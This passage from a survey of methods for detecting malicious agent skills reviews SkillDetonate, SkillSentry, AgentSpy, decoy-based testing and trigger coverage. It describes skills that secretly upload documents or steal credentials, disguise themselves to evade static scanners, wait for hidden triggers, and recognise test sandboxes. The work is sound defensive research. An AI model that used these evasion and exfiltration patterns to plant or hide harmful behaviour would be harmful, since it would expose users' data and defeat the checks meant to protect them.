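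The tester sets all these lists, but house-style would be awkward to test with them. A quarterly report would not normally be on the list of sensitive files, so the file layer would respond as if the report did not exist. If the tester added it to the list, the formatting script would receive a marker and have nothing to format. The design works well for credentials because a thief can send a key without understanding it. Testing a skill that handles documents would require a fourth kind of answer, containing real contents that the system still traces. The system could trace them through files and processes as before, but once the model had read the report, it could paraphrase it, and no marker would show where the words came from.

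### What SkillDetonate detected

Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on SkillJect, a synthetic benchmark of skills with planted harmful instructions. They made two disguised versions of each skill, one with the suspicious parts rewritten and one packed so that its real instructions appeared only during the run. This gave 600 test skills, 450 malicious and 150 harmless. SkillDetonate detected 96.7% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones. It also detected 89.3% of a fourth set, disguised with another team's method. They then tested SkillDetonate with each of its mechanisms removed in turn.

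| Version of SkillDetonate | Original skills detected | Rewritten skills detected | Packed skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98.0% | 96.7% | 95.3% | 2.0% |
| Without markers | 99.3% | 92.0% | 96.0% | 16.0% |
| Without feeding back new instructions | 98.0% | 96.0% | 30.0% | 0.7% |

The markers barely affect how many malicious skills SkillDetonate catches, but they prevent most of the false alarms. Without them, SkillDetonate cannot distinguish a skill that reads a key and also contacts a server from one that sends the key to the server. Feeding back new instructions makes packed skills detectable, but it may also slightly increase false alarms, which rose from one harmless skill to three. If a harmless skill saved notes as Markdown in its own folder, SkillDetonate would treat the notes as instructions.

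The second test used real malicious skills from a collection called MalSkillBench. SkillDetonate detected 87.3% of them on average across the same three forms. In most of the cases it missed, the agent had read the harmful instructions but not followed them. On the skills in their original form, Cisco's static scanner detected 98.6% and SkillDetonate 87.6%. On the rewritten versions, the scanner detected only 10.1%, while SkillDetonate still detected 83.8%. Ji and colleagues had tuned the rewriting against that scanner, so an ordinary attacker might reduce its detection rate less. But the scanner is open-source, so a determined attacker could do the same tuning. Running skills therefore helps most against attackers who know what the static scan looks for.

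SkillDetonate's 87.3% detection rate leaves out some of the hardest cases. Of the 703 real skills in the collection, Ji and colleagues excluded 81 whose harmful effect they could not reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. They regard the rate as a lower bound because they excluded these skills for engineering reasons. But a registry has to judge every skill it receives, and if SkillDetonate had missed all 81, its detection rate would have been about 77%.

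The false-positive rate is even less certain. The 2% figure rests on three false alarms in 150 tests (50 harmless skills in three forms each), all from the synthetic benchmark, and Ji and colleagues report no rate for real harmless skills. Even 2% would be high for a registry. If malicious skills were as rare as Liu and colleagues found (157 among 98,380), a test with SkillDetonate's error rates would raise about 14 false alarms for every malicious skill it caught, and a person would have to tell them apart.

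SkillDetonate used an average of 153 seconds and about 14,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per skill. Ji and colleagues consider this acceptable for a check that runs once, before installation.

### Whether to stop an attack or let it finish

SkillDetonate replaces the secret with a marker and lets the theft go ahead. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, instead stop harmful steps before they happen. Their agent, running Claude Opus 4.8 in a container, gets up to five minutes to try out a skill with harmless dummy inputs. It is told to treat the skill as untrusted, skip anything unsafe, and write down each skipped step with the reason. AgentSpy, by Bühler and colleagues, blocks nothing and confines the whole run to a small virtual machine.

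| | SkillDetonate | Truong-Le and colleagues | AgentSpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Container | Container | Virtual machine |
| What it records | System calls, file requests and the flow of sensitive data | System calls, network traffic, file changes and the agent's output | System calls for its security test, and network traffic for another analysis |
| Harmful steps | Go ahead, with markers in place of secrets | The agent skips them and notes them | Go ahead |
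| How it reaches a verdict | Two rules on data flow and writes | A score, which language models weigh with other evidence | Fixed rules on single system calls |

Truong-Le and colleagues score each suspicious pattern by its severity and the strength of the evidence. A pattern starts with 40, 70 or 100 points for severity, and keeps them all if the monitors recorded the behaviour. If the agent skipped a step but the instruction is in the skill's files, the pattern keeps 70% of its points, although a clearly dangerous command gets at least 85 points. If the only evidence is a remark by the agent, the pattern keeps 45%, up to a maximum of 25 points. The total is the highest of these scores, plus a tenth of each of the others and a bonus of up to 15 points for independent evidence, with a maximum of 100. A skill with a total of 35 or more counts as malicious.

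If rated at 70 points, the upload in house-style would score 70 if the agent carried it out and 49 if the agent skipped it. House-style would fail in both cases. If the agent only remarked that the skill might leak data, the score would be 25. These weights are plausible, but Truong-Le and colleagues set them by judgement and did not test how much the results depend on them.

Recording a skill's run makes the verdict more accurate, even when the run is cautious and skips the dangerous parts. In a test on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, language models that saw only the skill's contents detected 54 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 harmless ones. With the record of the run added, the same models detected 63 and wrongly flagged five. Adding the findings of a static scan raised detections to 68 with no further false alarms.

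If the agent skips a step, for example by refusing to run a downloaded program, the tester also can't observe the effects of that step or of any later step that depends on it. Research-lookup, a skill labelled harmless, tells the user to download and run an installer from a vendor's website. Its score from the run was 27.5, below the threshold, but the models still called it malware, partly because of that installer. Running the installer might have shown whether the skill was malicious.

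An agent told to distrust the skill will refuse steps that a user's agent would have carried out, so the run cannot show how likely the harm is in ordinary use. The agent also decides which steps are unsafe, and another agent might skip different ones. The sandbox built into many coding agents can also stop an attack partway, so the monitors never record the rest of it. A tester would have to switch that sandbox off and rely on the outer one.

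AgentSpy avoids these problems. Its rules cover reading secrets, changing files outside the agent's working folder, running untrusted programs or gaining privileges, and contacting untrusted hosts. Bühler and colleagues tested it on five attacks delivered through skills, running each five times with the malicious instruction and five times without. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy detected 14 of these. It raised no alerts in the 32 runs in which the agent did not carry out the attack. The test was small, covering only five attacks and one harness.

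In all four misses, a script added a malicious address to the settings of Git, a program for managing versions of code. The script changed a file inside the working folder and sent nothing, so no rule applied. The harm would have come later, when the agent uploaded code to that address. A contract that allows no configuration changes, like the one for house-style, would have caught the attack. AgentSpy instead applies the same rules to every skill and adjusts only its lists of exceptions.

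Letting an attack finish is risky because a malicious skill could attack someone outside the sandbox. A tester can reduce this risk by redirecting the skill's connections to mock servers that accept whatever it sends. That works when the skill sends out stolen data, but if it downloads a program that exists only on the attacker's machine, the tester would have to fetch a copy first and serve it from inside the sandbox.

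### Tools on someone else's server

A tester who can get the code of an MCP server can run it in a sandbox like any other program. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a sandbox that hosts MCP servers and logs the requests they send to outside services. If a mail tool secretly copied every message to a second address, the log could show it.

When the same tool runs on its operator's machine, the tester sees only the messages between the tool and the agent. The mail tool would report "message sent" whether or not it had made a copy. Even the list of tools comes from the server. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) observes that harnesses typically offer the model every tool on that list, including those the operator adds later.

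Besides checking the agent's side of the exchange, a tester could send decoys, such as a document containing an email address that appears nowhere else. If mail arrived at that address, someone would almost certainly have read the document or passed it on, but the tester would learn very little if none arrived.

Some tools do not respond usefully without a real account. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) describes a tool that edits user groups in Slack, a workplace messaging service. An attacker could plant instructions in a group's description, and the tool's source code suggested that these instructions would reach the agent. But Slack offers user groups only in paid workspaces, and the tool needs an access token with a particular permission and a user with the right role. A tester without all of these gets no successful response and cannot confirm the problem.

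At a larger scale, *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports full behavioural tests of 414 of 640 MCP servers found on the public internet. It also warns that a server in use may differ substantially from its registry entry, so a test result for the published code may not apply to the service people connect to.

The tester cannot return a remote server to a clean snapshot either. The server may retain data from earlier calls, and a dishonest operator could recognise the tester and make the tool behave well until the test ends. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol has no built-in way to check whether a tool's code or behaviour has changed since a user approved it. Test results for a remote tool therefore apply only to the calls the tester made, on the dates they were made. A shared standard should require these results to be labelled separately from those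 for tools the tester hosted, or users will assume that both checks were equally thorough.

### A standard agent execution environment

Two laboratories using the systems described above could disagree about a skill simply because they ran it under different conditions. Ji and colleagues point out that malware researchers largely solved a similar problem with shared sandboxes such as Cuckoo, which offered imitation network services, fake credentials and reproducible system images. They call for "a standardized agent execution environment" to do the same for agent skills, but do not specify one. It would have to standardise at least the following parts.

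| Part | What the standard would fix | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Operating system, installed programs, agent harness and their versions | A script fails in one laboratory because a package is missing |
| Accounts | Test accounts with stated roles, permissions and fake credentials | A skill stops at the login page and appears harmless |
| Mock services | Which services exist, how they answer and what data they hold | A payment goes through in one test and returns an error in another |
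| Clock | The date and time at the start, and whether time moves faster | Code that waits for a date runs in one laboratory only |
| Network rules | Which hosts a skill can reach, and what happens to other connections | A harmful download succeeds in one test and fails in another |
| Log format | The events to record, with their time, process, target and result | Two laboratories cannot compare their evidence |

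The image is hard to keep constant. Bühler and colleagues dropped 10 of 87 benchmark tasks because they could not reproduce the environment, either because a base image would no longer build or because packages conflicted. A standard would therefore need to store finished images as well as the recipes for building them. It would also need images for more than one operating system, because some of the skills that Ji and colleagues excluded do not run on Linux, and ClawHavoc's program stole passwords from the keychain on Apple computers.

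Existing test environments differ most visibly in their network rules. The containers in *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of agents' behaviour at work, can reach the open internet, but the tasks send their own traffic to controlled services. SkillDetonate also connects directly to outside hosts. *HarnessRisk* limits access separately for each test case. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for measuring agents' abilities, has an offline mode that keeps the available content fixed. This makes results easier to repeat but would stop a skill from fetching a new harmful program.

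The mock services need to behave much like the real ones, or skills will fail before they do anything worth recording. *AgentCanary* (2026) gives its mock services the same interfaces, data formats and basic functions as the real ones. Building and maintaining these for every service that skills use would be a large job, so a first version of the standard would probably cover mail, file storage, web pages and a few common business services.

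A standard could base its log on what AgentSpy extracts from system calls: the commands run, the files read or written, and the hosts contacted. Each entry should also show whether it came from the skill, the harness or the sandbox setup. The log would record the tool calls and the agent's final answer in separate fields, marked as the agent's own account.

Attackers can study a public standard. If every laboratory used the same user name, fake key and mail server, a malicious skill could look for them and do nothing when it found them. The standard should therefore fix the types of files and accounts in the sandbox and how the services behave. Each laboratory should generate new names, keys and documents for every run and store them with the log so that others can repeat the run.

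## Reaching harmful behaviour that waits for a condition

A standard environment makes runs in two laboratories comparable, but both laboratories can still miss the same attack. If a skill does something harmful only on the first day of a quarter, runs in mid-February will show nothing harmful. The condition that sets off a harmful behaviour is its trigger, and a tester has to create it, usually without knowing what it is.

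Some triggers are deliberate, such as a script that waits for a date so that reviewers won't notice it. Others come from the ordinary structure of a skill. If the house-style skill has a harmful instruction in its notes on password-protected reports, an agent won't follow it until someone gives the agent such a report.

### What a tester has to supply

Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill once, and they note that their sandbox may have lacked particular user inputs, credentials, environment variables, outside services or enough time. The table below gives a fuller list of triggers, sorted by what a tester would have to add to a run.

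| Trigger | Example | What the tester supplies |
|---|---|---|
| A file or credential | A script acts only if it finds a cloud key | A decoy of the right kind |
| A user request | An instruction applies only to password-protected reports | Requests that cover each use of the skill |
| A date or number of uses | A behaviour starts next quarter, or at the tenth use | A changed clock, or many uses in a row |
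| Earlier conversation | A skill acts on a note that it saved in an earlier session | Several linked sessions |
| A live outside service | A setup step downloads a program from a server | The server, or a realistic copy of it |
| Another installed skill | One skill leaves instructions that a second one follows | Both skills together |
| A particular model or system | A program runs only on Apple computers | Several models and system images |

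A tester can easily change the sandbox's clock to set off time-based triggers, but cannot try every possible user request. Starting every run from a clean snapshot also prevents triggers that depend on earlier uses or conversations from firing. To set these off, a tester would let files and memory persist through a series of sessions and restore the snapshot only between series.

A tester who hosts the code can change all of these conditions, but not the clock, files or memory of a remote tool's server.

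### How much of a skill an ordinary run uses

The obvious way to test a skill is to ask for what it advertises. *MalSkillBench* (2026), the collection that supplied SkillDetonate's real malicious skills, includes a procedure that does this with one prompt per skill. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes a wider set of prompts, with ordinary ones for the declared functions and hostile ones that probe for problems such as memory poisoning and privilege abuse.

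Ordinary requests leave much of a skill unused. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) measured how much by turning the instructions in each skill into separate rules, each with a condition and an expected action. One such rule is that when adding calculated values to a spreadsheet, the agent shall use Excel formulas. A run covers a rule if its condition arises, so this rule is covered only if the agent adds a calculated value. It then passes if the agent used a formula and fails otherwise.

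They applied this to runs from SkillsBench, a benchmark of how much skills help agents with their work. Across five combinations of agent and model, the runs covered only 38.66% to 45.51% of the rules on average. A language model assigned the labels and agreed with human labels on coverage in 88.58% of a sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but even a generous correction would leave a large part of the instructions unused.

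A security tester could use the same measure. The fourth step of house-style would become a rule that the agent shall send a copy to the validation service when the document is formatted. If the agent stopped after step three, this rule would be labelled "not covered". However, the measure does not extend to scripts. A script can contain a branch that no instruction mentions, so a run could cover every written rule without reaching that branch.

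### Covering combinations of conditions

Triggers can combine, as when a script acts only if a cloud key is present and a new quarter has begun. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. At SkillDetonate's average of 153 seconds a run, one machine would need about five years to test a single skill under all of them.

Software testers avoid testing every combination of conditions by covering every pair instead. A covering array is a table of tests in which each pair appears in all four settings: both off, both on, and each one on without the other. Five tests are enough for four conditions, compared with 16 for all combinations.

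| Test | Cloud key present | Report has a password | New quarter | Second skill installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The same construction covers 20 conditions with eight tests. In test 1, every condition is off. Each condition is then on in four of the other seven tests, with a different set of four for each condition. Take any two conditions:

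- Both are off in test 1.
- Both are on in at least one test, because two sets of four cannot fit into seven tests without overlapping.
- Each is on in at least one test where the other is off, because the two sets are different but equally large.

Eight tests can cover up to 35 conditions, which is the number of ways to choose four items from seven. Seven tests can cover only 15, too few for a list of 20. In general, N tests can cover as many conditions as there are ways to choose half of N, rounded up, from N − 1 items. Kleitman and Spencer, and independently Katona, proved that no arrangement can cover more, according to *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017).

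The method is much weaker against larger combinations. Any five conditions have 32 possible settings. Eight tests can cover at most eight of them, so they will usually miss a trigger that needs one particular setting of all five. Covering all 32 settings takes at least 32 tests, and more if every group of five conditions in the list must be covered.

Tests can often find accidental faults without trying every combination of conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied software failures from 1999 to 2004 and found that one or two conditions caused most of them. Failures became rarer as the number of conditions rose, and almost none needed more than six. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* gives a two-condition example, a program that fails when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. In several case studies, tests of all combinations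 of four to six conditions found every fault that exhaustive testing found, although NIST does not guarantee this in general.

Accidental faults usually depend on only a few conditions, because many conditions are unlikely to coincide by chance. NIST's finding about failures does not apply to an attacker who chooses the trigger to avoid the tests. If the test suite is public, the attacker can choose a combination that it leaves out, and for any five conditions on the list, at least 24 of the 32 settings are untested. Attackers do have a reason to keep triggers simple, because each added condition reduces the number of users the attack can reach.

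A laboratory can also make its tests harder to predict by deciding at random and in secret, for each condition, whether to swap "yes" and "no" throughout the array. The tests still cover every pair, and the author cannot know which larger combinations they will contain. However, they would still miss a trigger with five conditions at least three times in four.

Deciding which conditions to test is a bigger problem than the number of tests. A condition such as "a certain file exists" involves more than one yes-or-no question, because the tester doesn't know which file the skill looks for. The file's name is often in the skill's code.

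### How SkillSentry chooses its tests

SkillSentry, by Li and colleagues, reads a skill to find conditions worth creating, then runs it to see whether harm follows. Consider a version of house-style with no upload step, whose formatting script looks for a file of cloud credentials and sends it to an outside server if it finds one. In a sandbox without such a file, this skill would pass every time. SkillSentry would handle it like this:

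1. **Infer the contract.** SkillSentry derives a capability contract from the description, the user's inputs and the policy of whoever deploys the agent. House-style may read the report and write a formatted copy. If the skill asks for more access than its task needs, the contract stays the same.
2. **Derive tests from the source.** SkillSentry searches the instructions, scripts and dependencies for behaviour that might exceed the contract. For each one, it writes a test plan with the possible trigger, the expected action, the reason it may be excessive and the evidence that would prove it happened. Here the trigger is a credentials file, and the evidence would be its arrival at the outside server.
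3. **Discard unsupported tests.** A language model checks whether the cited parts of the skill support each plan. It does not judge whether the skill is safe.
4. **Add the smallest useful decoy.** SkillSentry prepares two environments from the same starting state. One contains only what the task needs. The other also contains a fake credentials file, with a unique mark and a monitor.
5. **Run the task four times.** The same agent gets the same request and the same budget in each environment, once with the skill and once without it.
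6. **Confirm the effect.** A second check looks for proof that the harmful action finished. A failed command is not enough, and neither is the agent's own account. A further review then asks whether the advertised task could have required the action.

The four runs of this version of house-style would give the following results.

| | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Without the decoy | The agent formats the report | The script formats the report |
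| With the decoy | The agent formats the report and leaves the key alone | The script formats the report and sends the key to the server |

Of the four runs, the theft occurs only in the one with both the skill and the decoy key. It does not occur with the decoy alone, which rules out the agent as the cause, or with the skill alone, which shows that the key's presence activated the behaviour.

One decoy may not be enough. If the script finds the key but stops because it also needs a settings file, SkillSentry adds that file in the next test, but only if both the source and the record of the run support the change. SkillSentry stops testing when it reaches the behaviour or has no supported change left to try.

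The result is one of three verdicts. "Unsafe" means that the skill caused at least one completed effect outside the contract, and that the source explains it. "No verified violation" means that all required tests finished without such an effect. "Unresolved" means that SkillSentry could not test a behaviour it had planned to test. If a skill's script waits for a service the tester can't imitate, the verdict would therefore be "unresolved" rather than "no verified violation".

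These verdicts depend on what is visible in the skill's source. If a skill downloads its harmful part later, or hides it well enough that no test plan includes it, SkillSentry could complete every required test and still return "no verified violation". SkillSentry also cannot derive tests for a remote tool whose code stays on the operator's server.

### Three skills that passed a review of their files

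Li and colleagues describe three skills that a language-model reviewer had accepted as normal and SkillSentry classified as malicious. The first, oura-briefing, was described as deleting temporary files only after the user confirmed, but its clean-up script had no such check. SkillSentry put marked files in the folder that the script cleans and ran the task without confirming any deletion. The script deleted files there, whereas a run without the skill left them in place. A second attempt gave the same result.

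The run proved that the script cleans up without the confirmation its documentation promises. The reviewer had missed this because it relied on the documentation. The evidence does not show that the script is malicious, since it cleans a temporary folder and a cache that belong to skill runs, and a careless programmer could easily have forgotten the confirmation. Under a contract that requires confirmation, omitting it is a violation whether or not it was deliberate.

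Mission Control, the second skill, advertised a read-only monitoring dashboard. Its optional setup script made a shared log folder writable by every user of the machine. The script could only change a folder that already existed, so SkillSentry had to create one first.

SkillSentry did not need a decoy to flag the third skill, EmotionWise. The skill sends a user's text to a scoring service, as advertised, and SkillSentry accepted that request. SkillSentry flagged the skill because it also read local files and credentials and ran two shell commands. Li and colleagues do not say whether the credentials included anything besides the skill's own key for the scoring service, so the case is hard to judge.

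### SkillSentry's results and cost

Li and colleagues report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged skills that are harmful. F1 is twice the product of recall and precision divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high. They tested SkillSentry on three collections and on four sets of skills disguised with attackers' methods that left the harmful behaviour intact.

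| Test set | Harmful skills detected | F1 | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmfulSkillBench (harmful skills only) | 99.50% | – | – |
| SkillTrustBench | 96.12% | 96.08% | 4.15% |
| MalSkillBench | 94.74% | 96.43% | 2.33% |
| Disguised skills, average of four sets | 93.59% | 92.95% | 8.18% |

On two further benchmarks, made by inserting a harmful capability into harmless skills, SkillSentry averaged an F1 of 86.32% and a false-positive rate of 3.94%. Its results for disguised skills varied widely across the four sets. It caught every harmful skill in two sets but only 76% in another, and in one set it wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless skills.

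F1 also depends on how common harmful skills are. Roughly half the skills in SkillTrustBench are harmful, judging by the published rates. If malicious skills were as rare in a registry as Liu and colleagues found, SkillSentry's rates on SkillTrustBench would produce about 27 false alarms for every malicious skill it caught, compared with 14 for SkillDetonate. However, a recorded effect and a matched run without the skill should make each alarm quicker to review.

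SkillSentry took an average of 119 seconds per skill on a sample of 200 from SkillTrustBench, and 52 and 78 seconds on samples from the other two collections. It was no slower than SkillDetonate, but it used about 195,000 language-model tokens per skill on the SkillTrustBench sample, roughly 14 times as many as SkillDetonate.

### What happened without each part

In an ablation study, Li and colleagues removed parts of SkillSentry one at a time to find out which mattered. When SkillSentry ran skills without guidance from the source, it detected only 8% of the harmful skills on SkillTrustBench and 4% on MalSkillBench. Removing the decoys cut average F1 on these two collections from 96.26% to 85.48%. Li and colleagues conclude that reading the source identifies what to test and that decoys make the harmful behaviour reachable.

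The percentages fit samples much smaller than the full collections. Most match a sample of 25 harmful and 25 harmless skills from each collection, where 8% is two skills and 4% is one. The precision figures also match these counts to two decimal places. Li and colleagues say they sampled only for the cost measurement, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The main results are given below as counts.

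| Version of SkillSentry | Harmful detected, SkillTrustBench | Harmful detected, MalSkillBench | Harmless flagged, SkillTrustBench | Harmless flagged, MalSkillBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running only | 2 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Reading only | 20 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 3 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Without decoys | 20 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| Without runs that omit the skill | 19 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
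| Without the review of legitimate uses | 19 of 25 | 22 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Without the check for completed effects | 14 of 16 | 19 of 21 | 2 of 11 | 1 of 2 |

Small samples alone do not explain the low detection rate without source guidance. Two detections in 25 could plausibly reflect a true rate as high as 26%, and one in 25 a rate as high as 20%. Both are far below the complete system's rate of about 95%.

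The evidence for decoys is much weaker. SkillSentry's review of legitimate uses can clear a flagged skill but, as Li and colleagues describe it, cannot add a finding. Removing the review should therefore never cause SkillSentry to miss a harmful skill. Yet the version without the review detected only 19 and 22 of the 25, about the same as the version without decoys, and its average F1 was 85.31%. The sampled skills may have been harder than the rest, or results may vary from run to run. In either case, much of the fall from 96.26% to 85.48% may be unrelated to decoys. To settle this, Li and colleagues would have to run the complete system on the same 25 and 25 skills.

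Removing the check for completed effects raised the false-positive rate on MalSkillBench to 50%. This is the least reliable figure because it could reflect one false alarm among two harmless skills.

Running skills without source guidance may work better than the 4% suggests. SkillDetonate does not use the source to choose its tests, and it detected 87.6% of the real MalSkillBench skills that it could run, in their original form. The collection's generated skills should be easy to trigger too, because *MalSkillBench* kept one only if an ordinary prompt produced the expected behaviour or, for some attacks, if the agent noticed the harmful instruction and refused it. The 4% probably reflects the missing stage in SkillSentry more than the limits of behavioural tests in general. For example, SkillSentry normally requires an explanation from the source before it reports a violation, and it may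 have had none without the source analysis.

The design principle still makes sense, even if the ablation measures its value poorly, because a tester who knows that a script looks for a cloud key can supply one without having to guess.

### Why SkillDetonate missed real skills

Ji and colleagues classified all of SkillDetonate's misses on real malicious skills by cause. In the largest group, the agent read the harmful instructions but did not follow them. Some of these instructions told the agent to fetch and run something, and others applied only under a condition that the agent judged false.

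A second group needed something that the sandbox lacked, such as a working server, an access key or an account with an online service. If the server meant to receive stolen data no longer exists, the skill may do nothing. The few remaining skills exceeded the 900-second limit.

Ji and colleagues attribute the first group to the nature of plain-language instructions and the other two to the engineering of their experiment. They consider none of the three a flaw in SkillDetonate's design, because it detected the effects that did occur. The distinction matters less to a registry, whose users would receive the missed skill whatever the reason. But it does show where more work would help. More money would allow better mock services and longer runs, while an agent that declines to follow an instruction requires a different kind of test.

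A refusal may also mean that the skill is harmless in practice, because most agents would refuse. A single clean run is not enough to tell whether most agents would refuse or the tested agent was unusually cautious.

### The limit that Cohen proved

No improvement in testing will catch every trigger. Cohen (1987) showed in *Computer Viruses* that a perfect defence against viruses is impossible in large classes of systems. Suppose a checker could always decide correctly whether a program is harmful. Somebody could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, does harm if the checker calls it harmless, and does nothing if the checker calls it harmful. The checker would be wrong in both cases, so no such checker can exist.

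Selcuk, Orhan and Batur include detecting trigger-based behaviour in their review of undecidable problems, which no general method can solve in every case. A program can be written to run a long calculation and do harm only if the calculation ends. To predict whether the harm will ever occur, a tester would have to predict whether the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs.

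The proof rules out a checker that always answers and is always right. It leaves several weaker aims untouched:

- **Recognising harm that has happened.** If a decoy key reaches an outside server, the tester does not need to predict anything.
- **Answering limited questions.** A tester can find out whether a script does harm within ten minutes in one fixed environment by running it there for ten minutes.
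- **Declining to answer.** The contradiction disappears if the checker can return "unresolved", because the program then has no prediction to defy.
- **Limiting what a skill can do.** A harness that blocks all network access for house-style prevents uploads on every date and under every trigger.

Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, similarly concludes that security researchers should redefine the problem and look for solutions that work well in practice. For agent skills, this means that testers should report the conditions they tried. "No violation in these 40 runs" can be true and useful, but no test can justify "this skill will never do harm".

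### Forced branches, varied environments and repeated prompts

Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent to follow every branch of a skill's instructions, including those an ordinary agent would skip. The idea comes from forced execution, in which malware analysts make a program run branches it would normally skip because an input is missing or the branch needs a different machine. Such an agent would address the main cause of SkillDetonate's misses, but Ji and colleagues have not built one.

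Such an agent would also cause false alarms. If a clean-up skill says "delete the old backups if the user agrees", an agent that follows every branch will delete them even if the user hasn't agreed. The record would then contain a destructive act that the skill allowed only with the user's agreement. A tester could avoid this by using forced execution only to find suspicious branches. For each one, the tester would create the real condition, give the task to an ordinary agent and see whether the harm still occurs.

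Forced execution also has technical limits. An agent can choose to follow an instruction in SKILL.md, but it can't change a compiled program's path that way. A branch that sends a key somewhere will also fail if there is no key, so forced execution still needs decoys and mock services.

Tan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on a milder approach. They took tasks that agents had failed and rewrote the skills to emphasise the instructions that the agents had broken. With up to three new attempts, agents completed an average of 16.0% of these tasks. The instructions were ordinary ones, and some of the gain may have come from the extra attempts. Still, if stronger wording fixes only about a sixth of failures, a tester probably cannot rely on it to make an agent follow harmful instructions that it has already declined.

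Varying the test environment helps reach harmful behaviour that depends on files, accounts, services or operating systems the sandbox would otherwise lack. It would have worked for some of the skills in SkillDetonate's second group. It also makes the sandbox harder to recognise, which helps against skills that hide their harmful behaviour during a test, as malware often does according to *Evasive Intelligence* (2026). However, every added environment multiplies the number of runs. SkillSentry limits the runs by creating only the conditions that a skill's source suggests, while a covering array can provide a fixed set of variations for every skill. The two methods work well together because the array can activate simple triggers that the source analysis missed.

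The simplest remedy is to repeat the prompts, as Liu and colleagues also did. This works well when the agent's choices vary by chance. If an agent follows a harmful instruction in one run out of five, five independent runs have a 67% chance of catching it. Rewording the request can also reach parts of the skill that the original missed. But if the skill waits for a file that the sandbox does not contain, no run will trigger the harmful behaviour, and more runs will only make the wrong result look better supported.

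When a planned behaviour does not occur, a tester should first find out why, because the remedy depends on the cause. If the agent skipped the instruction, the tester should try another prompt or a forced run. If the log contains a failed connection or a search for a missing file, the tester should supply the missing service or file. If time ran out, a longer run may be enough.

### What to do with an unresolved skill

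Some planned tests will still fail, so a registry needs a policy for the third verdict, unresolved. Publishing unresolved skills as though they had passed benefits attackers who make their skills hard to test, while rejecting them all excludes many harmless skills that need a paid account or an unusual device. Li and colleagues do not report how many skills SkillSentry left unresolved, so nobody can estimate the size of either problem from their results.

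A registry could ask the author of an unresolved skill for a test account or a working copy of the service, then repeat the test. An honest author has a reason to help, although the laboratory would need to check that the copy behaves like the real service. If the test still cannot run, the registry could offer the skill with the untested function switched off, or publish it with a statement such as "we could not test payments". A specific statement is more useful than a general warning because users who never make payments through the skill can ignore it.

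The record supporting the verdict should list each planned behaviour, the conditions the tester created, whether the run reached that behaviour, and any instructions that no run covered. Readers could then distinguish a skill that passed 40 relevant tests from one that formatted the same harmless report 40 times, and a second laboratory could concentrate on the gaps.

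## Getting the same verdict from different agents and laboratories

Suppose three laboratories test the house-style skill, whose fourth step uploads a report to a "layout validation service", in identical sandboxes and under the same contract. In the first, the agent uploads the report, and the skill fails. In the second, the agent finds the upload step suspicious and refuses it. In the third, the agent stops after checking the style guide and never reaches the upload step. A tester who looks only for forbidden effects would pass the skill in the second and third laboratories because of how the agents behaved, even though the skill's files were the same in all three.

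### Why agents behave differently

Verdicts can differ partly by chance, because a language model picks each piece of text from a range of likely ones, so the same agent can take a different path every time. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero does not solve the problem. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents 60,000 times and found that scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the usual settings. They attribute this to rounding in parallel arithmetic and the way servers group requests. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of the text, and the small differences grew into different solutions.

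Average scores hide much of the variation between runs. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, five identical runs gave overall scores with a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, but 16 of the 32 test scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. These errors average out in a benchmark score, but a certificate depends on the verdict for a single skill. The share of repeated tasks whose outcome varied also differed between models, ranging from 18% to 46% in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026).

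Verdicts also differ because developers train their models to refuse harmful instructions to differing degrees, and some providers add their own filters. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that the provider's filter halted as a possible cybersecurity risk before the agent had finished the task. The benchmark recorded "attack not observed", which a careless reader could mistake for a pass.

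The harness also affects the verdict, because it determines which tools the agent has, which actions need approval and how a skill reaches the model. Jin and colleagues tested 155 attacks delivered through skills and the files around them. With the model GLM-5.1, 50.3% succeeded in Codex CLI and 33.5% in Claude Code. With MiniMax-M2.7, the rates were almost the same (33.5% and 34.2%), so a laboratory cannot correct for the harness by adding a fixed amount.

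### How far the results spread

In *AgentTrap*, Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of agent matters. AgentTrap has 91 malicious tasks and 50 harmless ones. In each malicious task, a user makes an ordinary request, such as transcribing a recording, and an installed skill contains the attack. Ten of the malicious skills came from ClawHub, and the researchers made the other 81 by adding attacks to popular harmless skills. The attacks cover 16 kinds of impact, including data theft, poisoned configuration files, hidden email recipients and altered output. The researchers wrote down in advance what evidence would count as success for each attack.

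They ran eight models with a minimal set of tools and also ran six of them in a full harness. Every action went through the same sandbox. The table shows how many of the 91 attacks succeeded and how many the agent or harness explicitly blocked.

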